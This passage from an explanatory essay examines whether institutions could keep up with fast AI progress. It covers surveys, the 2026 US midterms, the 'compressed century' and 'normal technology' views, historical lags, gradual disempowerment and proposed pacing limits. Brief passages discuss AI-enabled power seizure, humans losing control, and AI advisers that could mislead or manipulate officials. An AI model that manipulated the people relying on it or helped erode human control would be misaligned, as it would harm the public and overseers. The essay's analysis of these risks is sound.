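| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance of a major harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public thinks a major harm event is only about half as likely as the experts do, so the second row alone doesn't show that the public fears AI. The superforecasters are the most hopeful group and also the most inclined to expect such an event, which makes sense if they expect AI to matter more than the other groups do.

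People also worry about AI's effects on specific abilities. About two-thirds of both experts and the public expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. But 58% of experts expect it to make people better at making difficult decisions, compared with only 37% of the public.

People can be sincerely worried about AI without considering it a priority. Epoch AI reports that the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem rose from about 0.4% to 0.6% in 2025. Over the same year, the leading AI companies' annualized revenue grew almost fivefold. The use of AI clearly grew much faster than public alarm, but some of that revenue came from businesses, so it doesn't show how worried individuals behaved.

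In July 2026, close to 200 economists and people in the industry signed an open letter called "We Must Act Now". In under 100 words, it warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and "over a vastly shorter time frame". *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution* (Wright, 2026) lists Clark, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The warning is about how quickly the economy could change, whether or not the progress is discontinuous.

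Signing takes little effort, and some of those who signed are still building the technology, which isn't necessarily hypocritical. Clark has written that slowing AI down would probably be good if everyone did it together, but that rival companies and countries are racing each other. Many Americans in 1946 likewise thought the atomic bomb was dangerous but beyond their control, though a founder of an AI company has far more influence over AI than they had over the bomb.

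*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue in the American elections of November 2026. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters can already see or imagine these effects in their own households, without having a view on when AGI will arrive.

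Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those that favoured more safety did well. These results are consistent with public support for regulation, but Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins for many reasons other than AI, and a group can do well by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

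The campaigns had fewer doubts about using AI. They and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, by one count reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026).

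## Could institutions keep up if decades of progress came in years?

If technology began to advance at ten times its old pace, a two-year term in the US House of Representatives would contain twenty years of progress, and a four-year term, as in many other legislatures, would contain forty. Some people who build or study AI expect a speed-up of about this size. Critics reply that an invention changes society only when people use it, and that adoption has usually taken decades.

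### A century in a decade

The phrase "compressed 21st century" comes from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guesses that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI". He uses that term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies.

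Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries might come ten times as often.

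Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He is also less confident about economic growth and government, where laws and habits slow change. Nuclear power and supersonic flight worked, but regulation and public fears greatly reduced their impact.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends the idea to technology in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI of a given ability was becoming ten times cheaper to run each year, while the computing power available to run it grew 2.5-fold. The amount of work AI could do was therefore growing by:

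10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year

If AI did as much research in one year as all human researchers combined, it could do about 25 times as much the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to bring roughly a century of progress in a decade, even if AI doesn't improve itself and developers soon stop adding computing power. Progress wouldn't necessarily speed up as much as research effort, because ideas get harder to find and experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics to speed up far more than drug development.

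To show what this would be like, they imagine the century after 1925 happening in ten years. Each event moves to a new date:

new date = 1925 + (real date − 1925) / 10

If history after 1925 had run ten times faster, scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb in early 1927. Astronauts would have landed on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the other advisers had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

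Faster progress is dangerous if, as assumed here, people don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of normal waking time. Elections, treaty talks and training would also still take much of the time they take now.

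Institutions could partly make up for this by working faster:

change during each decision = old amount × (speed-up of technology / speed-up of decisions)

If ten years of progress came every year, a legislature that takes three years to pass a law would see thirty years of progress in that time. Even if it worked twice as fast, it would see fifteen years of progress before the law passed.

### Why the effects may come slowly

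These calculations cover only new technology. Forty years' worth of inventions could arrive within one parliamentary term and still take decades to reach most people and change how they live.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes roughly this argument. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, adopting those products, and spreading the technology through the economy (diffusion). Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention doesn't make the others equally fast. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades.

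Factory owners, for example, could not get the full benefit of electricity just by replacing their steam engines with electric motors. They had to reorganise the whole shop floor. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses this example and adds that self-driving cars took decades because AI had to learn by doing. Products must become reliable as well as capable, users must learn what they are good for, and laws may have to change.

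People have particular reason to wait for better evidence before trusting a new technology if its mistakes could be dangerous. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and in a July 2026 lecture Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He allows that self-improving AI could be an exception to the framework, but he argued in the lecture that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though jobs would become radically different.

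In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than AI's abilities will. They criticise the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, and link it to AI executives who predict a compressed century. That link is not quite fair to Amodei, who lists "constraints from humans" among the main limits on AI and expects them to slow it heavily at first. He differs from the paper mainly in expecting AI to find ways around many of these limits within years.

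### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Whether institutions could keep up depends on how much of the usual delay is work that AI could do. Suppose a technology normally takes 30 years to change an industry, with 20 years spent developing products, redesigning jobs and training staff, and 10 spent settling laws and changing habits. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, the change would take 2 + 10 = 12 years. If the first part normally took 10 years and the second took 20, the change would take 1 + 20 = 21 years.

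Medicine shows why the split is hard to know in advance. Regulators approved the first messenger RNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, although clinical trials look like a fixed delay. Amodei argues that trials are often slow because most new drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes huge studies. AI could shorten trials by inventing drugs that work much better. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) reports that Kapoor and colleagues also use medicine as an example, but propose redesigning the trial process itself. In both cases people can reduce the delay, though the pandemic gave them unusually strong reasons to hurry.

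Adoption can also speed up suddenly when a product becomes good enough. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) acknowledges that slow diffusion may cause real delays but predicts fast uptake in some cases. An AI that uses a keyboard and takes instructions like an employee may require less reorganisation than electric motors did.

AI already seems to be spreading quickly in places where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect caution. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing safeguards. This is some evidence against slow diffusion, but it isn't decisive, because even slow adoption can outpace safeguards if they develop more slowly.

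### Which harms don't need wide adoption?

The atomic bomb destroyed two cities within a month of its first test. It didn't have to become cheap, reliable or widely used first. Similarly, a few people could use AI to design a biological weapon or attack computer networks while most businesses are still deciding whether to buy it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that a small group could use AI to seize a government or a company. They think this could happen before superintelligence exists to help prevent it. AI can also speed up AI research before it is widely adopted, because a company can use a new model in its own laboratory at once. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic did not depend on changes in hospitals or factories.

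Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but it may also make such harms harder to prevent. An attacker needs only one working method, while defenders may have to update millions of computers or vaccinate most of a population, and delays could leave everyone exposed to attack for longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to catastrophic risks is to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of current defences against AI risks. It is useful whether or not AI advances suddenly, but slow institutions would have to adopt much of it, so relying on resilience is not a reason to wait.

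### How long did institutions take in the past?

Earlier industrial revolutions gave governments a lot of time to respond. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019), a paper for the United Nations, dates the first one from 1770 to 1830. Steam power added little to British economic growth before 1830, and real wages did not rise until perhaps the mid-1800s.

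Institutions still responded late. In 1837, 67 years after Vickers and Ziebarth's starting date, a volume of parliamentary evidence on the "evils of the factory system" described child labour and machines that tore workers' skin down to the bone. At ten times the pace, those 67 years of progress would take less than seven years.

Lack of time was only one cause. Most mill workers could not vote, so Parliament had little reason to act even if it knew about their injuries. It was more flexible about property rights, and Vickers and Ziebarth consider its willingness to reorganise them an important driver of growth. Faster procedures might therefore have done little for the workers unless they also gained political power.

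Some of the most useful help came from policies designed for something else. England's Old Poor Law, from around 1600, was meant to help people through bad harvests, but two centuries later it also supported people whose livelihoods new machines had disrupted. In the United States, disability insurance grew as manufacturing jobs disappeared. Payments under both programs could rise without anyone predicting the technology or passing a new law.

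Vickers and Ziebarth conclude that governments have to improvise because breakthroughs are so hard to predict. Improvising takes time even when the danger is obvious. The treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere came 18 years after the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. If progress were ten times as fast, 180 years' worth would happen in that time.

### Is smooth progress safe?

Gradual progress gives people more warning, but they may not be able to act on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government even if AI improves gradually and no AI plots against them.

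People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions depend on them. Payments for labour make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator depends on police, who can refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, people would lose that leverage even if they kept the vote.

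Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded mainly by oil revenue instead of taxes, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might also become less responsive. This isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs people to run the state and most of the economy, so its example doesn't show what would happen if AI could do both.

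Competition would keep pushing companies and governments to hand decisions to AI. A company that insisted on human decisions could lose business to one that let a faster AI decide, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Many of these handovers would also bring benefits, such as less crime or better public services.

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy, could make things worse, because people would come to rely on the government for their living just as it stopped needing their taxes.

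A slow loss might also be hard to notice. If labour's share of output fell by one percentage point a year, it would halve in 30 years. But if people's idea of normal shifted as quickly as it did for the weather in Moore and colleagues' study, the share would never seem more than about five points below normal.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios hardly fight back. The scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. Kulveit and colleagues address part of this objection. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to resist together.

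Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social break before the technology arrives, much as bank customers who fear a collapse can cause one by withdrawing their money. If that is right, society could change abruptly even if the technology progresses smoothly, and the resulting conflict could itself be dangerous.

Neither argument has been properly tested. Labour's share of output has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, so a lasting fall would support the first step of the disempowerment argument. It would not show that people had also lost political control.

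### How much warning does each response need?

By late September 2026, governments had mostly responded to AI by debating, drafting and waiting, according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026). The table gives a rough comparison of the responses that would still work if governments waited longer and those that would not.

| Response | Warning needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
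| Protections that start automatically | None, once they exist | Choosing what should set them off |
| Treaties and new institutions | Years | Rivals may stop wanting a deal |
| AI advice for governments | Months, if officials already use it | People still have to agree |
| Limits on the pace of AI | Enough to check each step before taking it | Finding a measure that is hard to cheat |

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparing before anyone is certain that progress will speed up, because by then it could be too late. They think little would be lost from much of this preparation if the speed-up never came. But they would leave some problems for later, such as finding new drugs, because searching by hand makes less sense if AI will soon do it much faster.

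More warning can make some agreements harder to reach. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. They can agree to share while neither knows who will win. The evidence that convinces both countries that superintelligence is near might also show which is ahead, and the leader would then have less reason to share.

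MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. This could help if each advance looked too small to justify action. But people could still argue about whether that point had been reached. By OpenAI's figures, its agents already did more than half the work in August 2026 when measured by hours, but still less than half in October when measured by two-to-four-hour tasks finished without help.

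AI might help governments catch up by forecasting a law's effects, checking arguments or finding a deal that rivals would accept, but officials would need to have the tools beforehand. In early 2025, civil servants in sensitive British and American jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public.

Whether institutions can keep up therefore depends partly on which of AI's effects arrive first. Forethought's essay on early transformations describes one path on which AI changes little until AI research suddenly accelerates, and governments have to deal with superintelligence using today's tools. On another path, AI first improves how people find information and coordinate, so they are better equipped for what follows. Forethought suggests speeding up the development of such tools, but warns that they could mislead or manipulate the people who rely on them.

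Better advice can't remove every delay. Suppose a law takes three years, one for research and drafting and two for negotiation and votes. If AI did the first year's work instantly, the law would still take two years. At ten times the old pace, technology would make twenty years of progress in that time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that a bureaucracy could run without people, even with AGI. If politicians kept up by relying on AI for every decision, they would be bringing about the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

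Slowing AI down would give people more time to decide for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring safety tests before release, or helping a leading country gain a big enough lead that it has room to slow down. They also suggest starting the acceleration earlier, so that fewer easy improvements remain for AI to make all at once. This could lower the peak speed of progress but would also leave less time to prepare.

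A company can slow down on its own, but its rivals can carry on. OpenAI slowed down when it paused training for the second time since July, according to Parekh. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

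OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next)

A model that typically gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and can make it much better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

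One advantage of perplexity as a warning is that developers can forecast it, so they would know in advance when they were about to reach a limit, though not which new abilities the model would have. Testing those abilities directly would be more informative, but developers can only do that once the model exists.
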